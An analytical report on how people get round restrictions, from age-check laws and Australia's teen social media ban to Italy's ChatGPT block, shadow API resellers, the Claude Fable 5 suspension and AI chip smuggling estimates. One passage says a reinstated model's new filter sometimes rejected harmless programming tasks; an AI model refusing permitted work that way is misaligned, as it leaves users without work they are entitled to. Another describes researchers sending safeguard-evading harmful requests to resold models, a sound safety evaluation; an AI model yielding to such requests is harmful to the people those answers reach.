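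Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, measured the public's reaction through Google searches. They registered their method before the analysis, which made it harder to choose a method for its striking results. They compared each state that had an age-verification law with a combination of states without one, weighted to match its earlier search pattern. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main complying site were 51% lower than in the comparison, searches for the main non-complying site were 48.1% higher, and searches for VPNs were 23.6% higher. An earlier version of the study, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, estimated the drop in searches for the complying site at 46.6%.

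The 51% fall and the 48.1% rise are measured from different starting points, so their similar size doesn't mean that the second site gained almost everything the first one lost. If the complying site had attracted 100 searches before the law and its rival 50, the first would have lost 51 and the second gained only 24. Google's data can also fail to show which state a VPN user is in, so some of the apparent fall may come from people who were still using the first site.

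Searches for VPNs measure interest, which tends to peak early. Ford's study for the Phoenix Center, a think tank, found that VPN searches jumped by 47% in the week an age-check law took effect and stayed above normal for about 20 weeks. The increase could mean that thousands of people became regular VPN users, or that many looked once and gave up. People who already have a VPN don't need to search for one, so a return to normal search levels doesn't show that evasion has ended.

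*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) measured actual use more directly. It used records from about 550,000 American internet users who had agreed to install tracking software, which recorded visits with or without a VPN. It compared changes in states where Pornhub blocked access with changes over the same weeks in states where the site remained available. The table shows what happened to every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular sites.

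| Response | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that ignored the law | 50 |
| Continued on complying sites, mostly through VPNs | 30 |
| Moved from complying to non-complying sites | 10 |
| Stopped | 10 |

Among sites that complied, lawful use fell by about 50 hours and unlicensed use rose by 40, so the displacement share was about 80%. The share rises to 90% if the 50 hours on sites that ignored the law also count as unlicensed. Total use still fell by about 10%, and people did not move in detectable numbers to sites outside the top 25.

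VPN searches rose by a seemingly modest 23.6%, but VPNs account for most of the time people continued to spend on complying sites. Search figures can evidently understate evasion as well as exaggerate it, since one search may lead to months of use.

The browsing data leave out private browsing windows, and 87% of the devices in the sample are desktop computers, although most visits to pornography sites come from phones. The results cover only the first two months after each shutdown and end in 2024, before states such as Florida sued the non-complying sites.

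The most serious limitation is that the laws were meant to protect children, but everyone in the panel was an adult. Brown and colleagues found conflicting indirect evidence about children. People aged 18 to 24 were less likely to stop than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, which suggests that teenagers might also evade the rule. But use fell more on desktop computers in homes with children than in homes without, which suggests the opposite. The fall among children could be much larger or smaller than the 10% fall among adults.

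### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

Since December 2025, Australian law has required the main social media platforms to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. The platforms can face penalties, but teenagers who stay on face none.

Two surveys in early 2026 found that most teenagers had stayed on social media despite Australia's ban. In a March survey of 1,050 Australians aged 12 to 15 by the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide-prevention charity, more than 60% of those who had accounts before the ban could still use at least one (Fortune, 2026). *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from March and April in which about 27% of 14- and 15-year-olds were complying.

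Compliance then fell further. The Max Planck Society's *Social media* reports 6% in a June follow-up survey of 792 teenagers, while Bursztyn and colleagues report about 5%. Some of the teenagers surveyed were too old for the ban to cover, so the compliance rate is based on fewer than 792 answers. Only 423 of the 792 had taken part in April, so a change in who responded could explain some of the drop, though probably not most of it.

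Much of this continued use involved no evasion by teenagers, because platforms didn't apply the restriction. According to Fortune, about two-thirds of young users said the platforms had done nothing about their existing accounts. The internet regulator has called for an investigation of the five largest platforms over possible breaches. Suppliers that didn't comply also accounted for much of the use that continued under the American age laws, since half the browsing time was already on sites that ignored the rule.

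A count of closed accounts would also be a poor guide to how many teenagers have left, since one person can have several accounts or open another. Compliance surveys avoid this problem, but they count a teenager who has cut back from three hours a day to half an hour as still breaking the rule. If Australians responded as VK users did, with most staying but doing less, these surveys would miss most of the ban's effect. A compliance rate also can't show whether the teenagers who left spend the time with friends or on another app that the law doesn't cover.

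### Waiting for friends to leave

A teenager who would prefer to leave social media may not want to leave alone. The young Australians in the study by Bursztyn and colleagues said, on average, that two-thirds of their peers would have to comply before they would. They also thought that those who complied were less popular.

These answers could explain why compliance collapsed. Suppose that three in a group of ten friends leave when the ban begins, but each would stay away only if at least six of the others did too. The three feel left out and come back, so compliance falls to zero. If eight had left at the start, each would have had seven friends offline and would have stayed away. The same ban and the same preferences can therefore lead to widespread compliance or almost none, depending on how many people leave in the first few weeks.

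The explanation relies on what teenagers say they would do, and people often misjudge how they would act in situations they have never faced. It would be more convincing if compliance had held up in schools where most pupils left the platforms early. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Why Bans Fail* (2026) contrasts the Australian pattern with that of young adults who gave up smoking, among whom well-connected people tended to quit together. The paper suggests that high compliance would last only if enough teenagers complied and continued to prefer complying.

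### Why the studies differ

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from what the researchers counted.

| Restriction | Measure | Share that continued |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram in China | People posting on an average day | 53% |
| VK in Ukraine | People logging on after a month | At least 90% |
| Complying pornography sites in the US | Hours spent, in the second month | About 60% |
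| Social media for Australians aged 14–15 | People not complying | 73% in March–April, about 95% in June |

Posting and hours, the two measures of how much people used a service, fell more than the two measures of whether they used it at all. A restriction that relies on inconvenience seems to reduce use more than it reduces the number of users. Such a restriction is partly successful against harms that grow with time spent, but it may do very little to prevent harms that one user can cause in a single session.

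A sudden block probably increases evasion at first. Hobbs and Roberts argue that people interrupted in the middle of a conversation or project have a strong reason to regain access at once. They note that China slowed Google down for years before blocking it completely in 2014, which may have let users drift away without getting a VPN. But Ukraine's ban was as sudden as the Instagram block, and activity on VK still fell. Suddenness may therefore explain why people learn to evade a restriction better than how much they keep evading it. Italy's 2023 block of ChatGPT was also a sudden restriction on a service people already used.

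Substitutes help explain how users responded to these restrictions, but a good substitute reduces unlicensed use only if it is lawful. Instagram had no close equivalent among the services China allowed, while VK users could move to Facebook. American pornography users also had good substitutes, but those sites ignored the law.

Friends can give people a reason to stay on a restricted site or to leave it. People have more reason to stay on a photo-sharing site if their followers are still there, which fits the finding that the most popular Instagram users stayed. Ukraine blocked VK for people of every age, so groups of friends had reason to move together. Australia's rule covers only under-16s, many of whom have older friends and siblings whose accounts remain legal. Friends matter least for pornography, since most people don't care which site their friends use.

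The Beijing experiment differs from all of these because the students had not been in the habit of using the blocked sites. It comes closer to a licence freeze, which keeps newcomers out, while the Instagram block resembles suddenly withdrawing permission from existing users. On this evidence, a freeze should produce less evasion at first than a withdrawal. But the students had grown up in a country where few people used the blocked sites, whereas newcomers shut out by a freeze can see licence holders using the technology every day, so they may know what they are missing and want it more than the students did.

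## Measurements of AI use under access restrictions

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, four months after its release. The authority said that the chatbot's developer, OpenAI, had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train it. It lifted the block on 28 April, after OpenAI had responded to its concerns. ChatGPT remained available in neighbouring countries, so economists could use people there as a comparison group.

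### Italy's block of ChatGPT

The first results came out before the block ended. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 developers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days of the block and then recovered.

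The 50% refers to releases, the finished versions of a program that a developer publishes for others to install. Only about 2.4% of the developers published one on an average day, and the block reduced this by 1.2 percentage points. Given the margin of error, the true fall could be anywhere from about 10% to 90%. The fall appeared only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Broader measures of these developers' activity did not change significantly, and neither did any measure for the other developers.

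*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced that paper a year later. It studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and covered the four working days on either side of the weekend when the block began. The main results no longer include releases as a separate measure, and they show no significant change in overall output.

The new paper instead found that the effects differed with developers' experience. Developers with newer accounts, a proxy for less experience, were about 10% more likely to do some work on GitHub in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of the code they proposed. Experienced developers produced about as much as before but closed fewer issues (the bug reports and other tasks on a project's list).

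A study that tests many outcomes will find some apparent effects by chance, so the researchers also report results corrected for this. After the correction, the evidence for a rise in accepted code remains strong, but the evidence that less experienced developers did more work and that experienced developers closed fewer issues becomes weak.

Losing access to a chatbot might help a beginner if the chatbot was often wrong. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which ChatGPT answered 517 programming questions and got 52% of them wrong, and people overlooked its errors 39% of the time. They also consider whether ChatGPT was a distraction. Either way, the result concerns the ChatGPT of early 2023, and chatbots have since become much better at programming.

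A third study reached the opposite conclusion about beginners. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block until four weeks after it. Italian developers' output fell by 6.4% during the block, and output among the newest quarter of users fell by 15.2%.

| | Time compared | All developers | Less experienced developers |
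|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 version | Two working days before and after | Releases halved among those with an affiliation, no clear change in other measures | Not the main comparison |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | Four working days before and after | No clear change in output | More accepted code, perhaps more output |
| Bonabi and colleagues | Eight weeks before, four weeks during | Output down 6.4% | Output down 15.2% |

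Bonabi and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study's short window, because software takes longer than a few days to write. But they report much the same results when they use only the first week of the block, which includes the four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied, so the length of the window can't be the whole explanation. The two teams also chose different comparison countries, and Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a developer did any work on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much.

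Output among the newest users was still about 8% below its earlier level in the four weeks after ChatGPT came back. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that the block had a lasting effect on how beginners worked. But activity among new Italian users may have been falling for some other reason, in which case the block caused less of the 15.2% fall.

### How many Italians got round the block

Interest in bypass tools rose during Italy's block, a finding that appears in both the first and second versions of the paper. Kreitmeir and Raschky used other European Union countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the block. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on Google's 100-point scale. The increase faded over the next three days and averaged 21 points for the week. About 9% more people than expected used one part of Tor, a network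 for anonymous browsing.

Neither figure measures how many people kept using ChatGPT, and people may have used Tor for other reasons. As with the American age-check laws, the quick fall in searches doesn't show that evasion stopped.

Employers' IT rules may have limited evasion more than the block did. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many organisations do not allow VPNs or Tor on their devices and networks, so workers may have been able to use these tools only at home.

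Bonabi and colleagues argue that VPN use did not distort their results. They reason that few developers would have had a VPN in the first week, so similar results for that week suggest that VPNs made little difference later. The search data weaken this argument because interest in VPNs peaked on the first working day. If many developers got round the block from the start, both studies underestimate the effect of losing access to ChatGPT.

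The two teams also disagree about whether Italians had legal substitutes. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Italians could still use two rival chatbots, Claude and Google's Bard. Bonabi and colleagues found that Bard reached the European Union only in July 2023 and Claude only in May 2024. If they are right, neither was a legal substitute in Italy.

Italian developers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes lines of code. To test whether they switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in other languages. Output fell by 5.2% in the supported languages and by 8.5% in the others. The researchers treat these figures as similar and conclude that developers did not switch in large numbers. The smaller fall in supported languages is consistent with some switching, but the estimates are too imprecise to show whether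 any took place.

These results can't be used to calculate a displacement share, because output depends both on how many people lost access and on how much each of them relied on ChatGPT. A 6% fall in output could mean that 60% of developers lost a tool that had contributed a tenth of their output, or that 20% lost one that had contributed nearly a third. And if some people work better without the tool, a large loss of access could have only a small overall effect.

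### ChatGPT in scientific papers

Italy's block lasted four weeks. People in China, Russia and Iran have never had lawful access to ChatGPT, because OpenAI doesn't offer it there. China also restricts foreign AI services.

Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, looked for signs of ChatGPT in about 340,000 scientific preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Early versions of ChatGPT had a recognisable style, which included frequent use of words such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers took thousands of abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart. The classifier uses all the words in an abstract, so a single "delve" is not enough to identify it as ChatGPT-polished.

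The classifier wrongly flagged 2% to 4.5% of abstracts from before ChatGPT existed, depending on the preprint server and on whether the authors' countries later had access. Bao and colleagues also tested it on 70 papers whose authors had declared using AI, and it did better than two commercial detectors. Its error rates were not significantly higher for countries without access, which matters because some detectors wrongly flag people writing in a second language.

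By August 2023, the classifier flagged 22.29% of preprints from China and 11.07% of those from countries with legal access. In the first ten weeks or so after ChatGPT's launch, until early February 2023, when it was the only major public chatbot, the difference between countries with and without access was not statistically significant.

| | First ten weeks | Whole period |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | No difference | 7.9 points higher without access |
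| Computing, mathematics, physics and other fields | 2.1 points lower without access, not significant | 2.2 points higher without access |

The 2.1-point gap is probably a classifier error. The classifier had already flagged 1.7 points fewer abstracts from the restricted countries on that server before anyone could have used ChatGPT. The first ten weeks are also a weak test, because people everywhere were only beginning to use the chatbot, so a restriction could not have reduced use by much.

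The restricted group includes only preprints whose authors were all in countries without legal access. A paper by one scientist in Beijing and another in Boston therefore counts as having access. This makes the comparison more reliable, because the Boston author could have legally used AI to polish the abstract.

### Whether the restriction reduced use

The study is strong evidence that the restriction did not stop Chinese scientists from using ChatGPT. The 22% rate is far above the classifier's error rate. Most of this use also came before a legal Chinese product could explain it. Baidu's Ernie Bot, the first major Chinese chatbot, was open only to a limited number of invited users until 31 August 2023.

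Showing that the restriction did not *reduce* use is much harder, because nobody knows how many Chinese scientists would have used ChatGPT if it had been legal. They had good reason to want it, since most leading journals publish in English. If 22% would have used it with legal access, the restriction had no effect on the rate of use and the displacement share is 100%. If 30% would have, the share is about 74%, and if 44% would have, it is about half. All three are compatible with China's rate being twice that of countries with access.

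Bao and colleagues address this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, such as China and South Korea, because scientists there should have a similar need for help with English. Use again did not differ significantly in the first ten weeks, and over the whole period it was 2.2 percentage points higher in the restricted countries. They conclude that there is no evidence use would have been substantially higher without the restriction.

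That comparison is mostly between Chinese scientists and their neighbours, because more than 80% of the preprints from restricted countries are Chinese. Chinese scientists may have used ChatGPT more for reasons unrelated to the restriction, such as greater pressure to publish. Many also had years of experience with blocked websites, so the gateway effect may have made ChatGPT easier for them to reach. A similar restriction might work better in a country where few people have bypass tools.

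Bao and colleagues' charts also show higher AI use in the other restricted countries than in countries with access, though lower than in China. These figures are less certain because less than a fifth of the preprints from restricted countries came from outside China.

Abstracts may also be a poor guide to other uses of ChatGPT. If American scientists mostly asked it for help with code, while Chinese scientists mostly asked it to correct their English, the classifier would miss more of the American use. The researchers acknowledge that scientists may be better than most people at getting around a restriction.

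Evading the restrictions seems to have been easy enough that a modest benefit was sufficient reason to do it. Biomedical preprints that showed signs of ChatGPT use attracted slightly more views and downloads than others by the same senior author, but showed no clear difference in citations or in the standing of the journals that later published them. These measures leave out the time authors saved, which may have been their main reason for using ChatGPT.

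### What changed after 2023

Bao and colleagues studied a weaker restriction than the one that followed. In July 2024, OpenAI took further steps to block software in unsupported countries from connecting to its models, after it continued to detect such connections from China.

Chinese users also gained much better legal substitutes, so a Chinese scientist who wants help with an English abstract no longer needs an American chatbot. According to the newsletter article *The Undercut*, by June 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu had released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that scored within a percentage point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of long, multi-step work, at about a fifth of the cost.

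Repeating the study today would therefore not reliably measure unlicensed use. An abstract might have been polished with a lawful Chinese model, and newer models do not necessarily share early ChatGPT's vocabulary. The 2023 figures describe a period when the restricted product had almost no legal competition. Theory and the evidence on blocked websites both suggest that unlicensed use should be lower once good legal substitutes are available.

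Some users, though, need a specific model. A researcher measuring how well GPT-5 performs has to use GPT-5. Such demand helps explain why a market in resold access continued.

### Resold access to AI models

Companies such as OpenAI and Google sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send questions and receive answers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined resellers they call shadow APIs. These resellers claim to provide the official models, serve places where the developers do not sell them, and do not disclose how they obtain access.

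The researchers began with 2,113 papers with published code from two leading AI conferences in 2024. The code for 92 of these papers called a commercial model, and 21 of the 92 (23%) used a shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same resellers, and eventually identified 17 services in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review.

The 23% is the more useful figure because it is a proportion. The 187 papers show that the practice is common, but not what share of AI research relies on it. Neither figure includes researchers who keep their code private.

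Not all of this is displacement. Most of the authors worked at institutions in places such as China, where they could not lawfully buy access to some models, but the resellers also offered discounts and sold access to models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Some customers may therefore have used resellers to save money rather than to get around the restrictions.

### What customers of resellers receive

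Zhang and colleagues bought access to eight models from each of three popular resellers and gave them the same tests as the official versions. They also ran an identity check, in which they sent a model a set of questions and compared its answering style with that of known models.

| Reseller | Average accuracy gap, maths and science | Average accuracy gap, medicine and law | Identity checks failed |
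|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.8 points | 17.0 points | 5 of 8 |
| E | 2.6 points | 15.7 points | 2 of 8 |
| H | 6.5 points | 14.8 points | 4 of 8 |

The largest gap between official and resold versions in medicine and law was 47.21 percentage points, for Google's Gemini-2.5-flash on questions from an American medical licensing exam. The official version answered 84% correctly, and the resold versions about 37%. The resold versions of this model did almost as badly on legal questions, and the model accounts for most of the average gap in medicine and law. Resold versions of the other two models tested came much closer to the official ones.

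Eleven of the 24 identity checks (45.83%) failed, and another three matched the right model, but unusually weakly. When Zhang and colleagues tested the check on models whose identity they knew, it wrongly failed 3% of the correctly labelled ones. If it was equally accurate on the resellers, false alarms would explain perhaps one of the 11 failures.

A failed check did not always mean the customer received a cheaper model. In six of the 11 cases, the closest match was a small open-weight model or a version without the advertised reasoning ability. For example, two resellers' versions of GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller Chinese model. In the other five, the closest match was a related model from the same developer, sometimes a newer or larger one. Those cases could reflect careless labelling or the difficulty of telling closely related models apart.

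The identity check doesn't explain the worst result either. Gemini-2.5-flash's accuracy collapsed, yet the check matched the model at all three resellers, although one match was weak. The resellers' scores were nearly identical, which suggests a common cause, possibly a shared supplier or the same faulty settings. Zhang and colleagues say that performance tests alone cannot establish the reason.

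Safety behaviour is also less predictable for customers who use resellers. The researchers sent each model harmful requests designed to get past its safeguards and scored the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more harmful answers. On one test, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 through the official channel and about 0.67 through the resellers. On another, GPT-5-mini scored higher through one reseller (0.04) than through the official channel (0.02). A lower score may not mean a safer model, because an answer must be both harmful and valid to score highly, and a less capable model gives fewer valid answers.

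Privacy is harder to measure, but customers have little protection. Of the 17 services, 15 were run by individuals who did not clearly identify themselves, and only one had a valid company registration. The services often lacked privacy policies and terms of service. Everything customers send passes through the reseller, and those who don't know who owns the business have no obvious way to complain if it keeps or sells their data. Four services had closed by the time the paper was finished.

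People who rely on the results may be harmed as well. A paper that reports GPT-5's performance may describe another model, and neither its authors nor its readers can tell. A safety paper could make the official model look more or less dangerous than it is.

### Poor access and total harm

These losses affect whether a restriction increases total harm. On the medical exam, the resellers' version of Gemini-2.5-flash gave about 63 wrong answers per 100, compared with 16 for the official version. If harm were proportional to wrong answers, a restriction would increase total harm once its displacement share exceeded about 26%. This was the worst case in the audit and is not typical. For a reseller whose model performed almost as well as the original, the threshold would be close to 100%.

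The calculation also assumes that the restriction is meant to protect users. A government that wants to keep a capability away from a rival might consider the same results a success, since many customers who evaded the restriction did not get the model they paid for. Counting them as full users would overstate the rival's access to the capability. But 10 of the 24 checks of model identity found nothing wrong, and a determined buyer could try several resellers and keep the best.

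Zhang and colleagues audited only three of the 17 services in detail, and they do not extend those results to the other 14. They chose the three partly for their popularity. Less popular resellers could be worse, or they could be unpopular for reasons unrelated to quality.

### Use against an employer's rules

Employers also restrict AI, and their rules can cover legal tools. Bao and colleagues cite research published by the software company Salesforce in 2023, titled "More than Half of Generative AI Adopters Use Unapproved Tools at Work".

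Unapproved use includes more than forbidden use, since an employee whose company has no AI policy may use an unapproved tool without breaking any rule. The figure is also a proportion of current AI users, so it leaves out people who obeyed a ban and stopped. If 100 people at a company used AI before a ban and 10 continued afterwards, all current users would be using it without approval, but the displacement share would be only 10%.

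Workers may also be reluctant to admit using tools their employer has not approved, which would make surveys underestimate unapproved use. Bao and colleagues used a classifier instead of a survey partly for this reason. Counting employees whose companies have no rule would instead make surveys overestimate evasion.

An employer has some advantages over a government in enforcing a restriction. It controls the work computers and the network, and it can provide an approved alternative. But it has much less control over employees' own phones, and an employee can easily move a small task from a work computer to a phone.

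### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A supplier that withdraws a model ends permission for everyone using it, much as an expiry rule does. But nobody knew in advance when Claude Fable 5 would be withdrawn, so customers could not finish their work on it first. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's order arrived at 5.21pm Eastern Time on 12 June, and the company had to disable the model abruptly.

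Until the suspension ended on 1 July, customers had legal substitutes. They could still use Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, often on the same account, or they could switch to a rival. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, described the suspension as an opening for Chinese companies because it had raised doubts about how far customers could rely on American AI.

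*The Undercut* claims that American companies' use of Chinese AI surged during the suspension, but most of the shift in the data it relies on came earlier. The broadcaster CNBC obtained the data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Chinese models' share of business traffic there was above 30% every week from early February, up from 4.5% a year earlier, and peaked at 46% in June.

Price is a more likely explanation for the longer trend. Chinese open-weight models cost 60–90% less than American ones, according to an OpenRouter representative cited in the article. Their share also hadn't fallen by 7 July, nearly a week after Fable 5 returned. If the suspension had been the main cause, one might expect some customers to have switched back by then.

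In its first week on Vercel, a platform for building software, GLM-5.2's daily traffic rose 27-fold and its number of customers 80-fold. Any successful new model grows by large multiples at first because it starts from almost nothing. The figures also imply that average use per customer fell by about two-thirds, as would happen if many people were only trying it out.

Fable 5 had been on sale for only a few days when Anthropic switched it off, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and it can't have had much traffic. Withdrawing a model that businesses had used for a year would be a much better test of where users go when they lose access.

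Use after the suspension is also hard to interpret because the product had changed. Fable 5 returned with a new filter that blocked sensitive requests and sometimes rejected harmless programming tasks, and subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on the model, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reported that Anthropic then planned to remove the model from ordinary subscriptions and charge by use, but postponed this after complaints. A customer who stayed away in July might have found a better product during the suspension or disliked the new limits or the price.

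Fable 5 levelled off at 11% of spending on Anthropic's AI tools among 70,000 American businesses, according to data from the payments company Ramp. Channel 24's *Пользователи массово отказываются от лучших продуктов Anthropic в пользу дешевых аналогов*, a second-hand report of the figures, says companies kept Fable 5 for their hardest tasks and gave routine work to cheaper models, including older Anthropic models and open-weight models from China. It attributes this to cost. Ramp's figures do not separate businesses that lost access in June from those that first tried the model later.

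The suspension probably produced very little unlicensed use of Fable 5, because Anthropic switched the model off for everyone and left no official service to resell. A seller who claimed to offer Fable 5 in late June would most likely have been supplying something else. When a developer blocks only one country, resellers can still use accounts in another. If Anthropic had been able to exclude only foreign nationals, as the order required, American accounts would have become valuable to resellers and the restriction would have been harder to enforce.

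OpenAI's next release was closer to a licence freeze. According to *The Undercut*, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 for its first 13 days only to about 20 organisations that had passed vetting coordinated with the government. The model went on general sale on 9 July. Those without access had never used it and probably did not expect a long wait, so few had much reason to look for unlicensed access.

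## Estimates of illegal trade: export controls on AI chips

Companies that train AI models need thousands of specialised chips, and the ones they want most come from the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a US government licence to send the most advanced of these chips to China. Smuggling chips leaves more evidence than reselling access to AI models, because smugglers have to obtain the chips from a supplier, move them across borders and find a buyer. Researchers have used this evidence to estimate the size of the illegal trade.

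### How the licensing rules have changed

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who gets a licence. A year after the first rule, it kept the licence requirement for the whole of China and extended the controls to more chips and more countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). Nvidia had designed the H20, a chip for Chinese customers that complied with the controls. The US government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025 but reversed this decision in July.

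In December 2025 President Trump announced that the government would allow sales of a more powerful chip, the H200, in return for a 25% fee, as JD Supra reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put this into effect with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS now considers applications to sell the H200 and weaker chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them. The exporter must show that the sales won't delay American customers' orders, and an independent American laboratory must test samples. Shipments of a chip to China also can't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, so the limit rises with American sales, unlike Beijing's fixed quota of number plates. BIS still presumes that it will refuse applications for faster chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

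Another rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It covers computing power that data centres abroad rent to Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees an elevated risk that the chips will be diverted. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports.

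Congress may add further controls. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require checks, such as location tracking or audits, that exported chips have not been diverted. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that a House committee passed the bill in March 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in December to include it in the annual defence bill. It was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

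The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that this is too slow and that the bill does not require audits to be unannounced.

### Counting the alleged cases

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate of the illegal trade. It estimates how many chips smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. The estimate is in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing capacity, because a newer chip such as the B200 can do the work of several older ones.

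Its first method starts with indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025. The resulting database leaves out attempts known to have failed.

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 27,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

Two cases make up almost 90% of the total, and both are uncertain. In the first, the Justice Department charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China, according to Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand*. The indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million of servers reached China, although it says that most of the servers a front company ordered went there.

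The second concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centres. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or they may be somewhere else.

Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It also assumes that about 80% of what the sources report is accurate. Using the middle of each range reduces the total from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 191,000, and adjusting for accuracy reduces it to about 153,000.

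### Adjusting for undetected smuggling

The next step accounts for undiscovered smuggling. Epoch AI's central assumption is that about a quarter of all smuggling has been discovered, so multiplying the 153,000 by four gives a total of about 610,000. The full model repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from each input's range. Its median estimate is about 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

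Most of this interval's width comes from the assumed detection rate. The report's main text puts the rate between 10% and 80%, though a note gives the upper end as 60%. The same rough calculation gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents if 80% of smuggling has been detected, and about 1.5 million if 10% has. These figures are close to the ends of the published interval.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its central estimate of it partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are detected about 25% and 33% of the time. It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments. That is plausible, but tax evaders and chip smugglers face different investigators, and a small change in the assumed rate greatly changes the estimated total of smuggled chips.

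The detection rate may also change. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill that would give whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that result from their reports. If the bill becomes law, known cases could rise without any increase in smuggling.

### Counting the sellers in China

Selling these chips inside China is legal, so sellers can advertise and journalists can count them. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and a month later the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips.

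Epoch AI's second method multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. It assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025. Each usually sells between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 sellers handling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 a year. Some companies arrange their own imports, so the method assumes that only about 82% of smuggled chips pass through these sellers. Dividing the example's total by 82% raises it to about 146,000.

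This method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents over the two years, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The upper end is high because the model includes cases where many sellers each sell large quantities. Sales per seller are especially uncertain because an order might range from a few dozen chips to 2,000.

### Combining the two methods

Every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so the two methods should produce similar estimates. Epoch AI combines them by repeatedly drawing one estimate from each and taking a weighted average that favors the one based on alleged cases. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

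A weighted average of the two medians would be below 615,000, because the lower one gets more weight. The combined median is higher because both methods allow a small chance of a very large total. Suppose two methods each give 1, 2 or 6 with equal probability, so each has a median of 2. The average of one independent draw from each has a median of 3.5, because a single 6 raises the average to at least 3.5.

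Averaging also narrows the interval, since the two draws are rarely both extreme in the same direction. The combined interval therefore starts at 290,000, above the lower bound of either original interval. This narrowing is justified only if the two methods' errors are largely independent, but the methods share some evidence. Five of the smaller cases appear in both databases, and some chips that journalists saw on sale may have come from the Supermicro scheme. An analyst who trusted only the alleged cases would have a lower central estimate and could not rule out a total below 200,000.

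### The CNAS estimate

The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, estimates in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but says the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its model covers small orders through shell companies and larger ones through cloud companies set up as fronts.

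Epoch AI compares its results for the following year with an estimate by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. The table gives the medians.

| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
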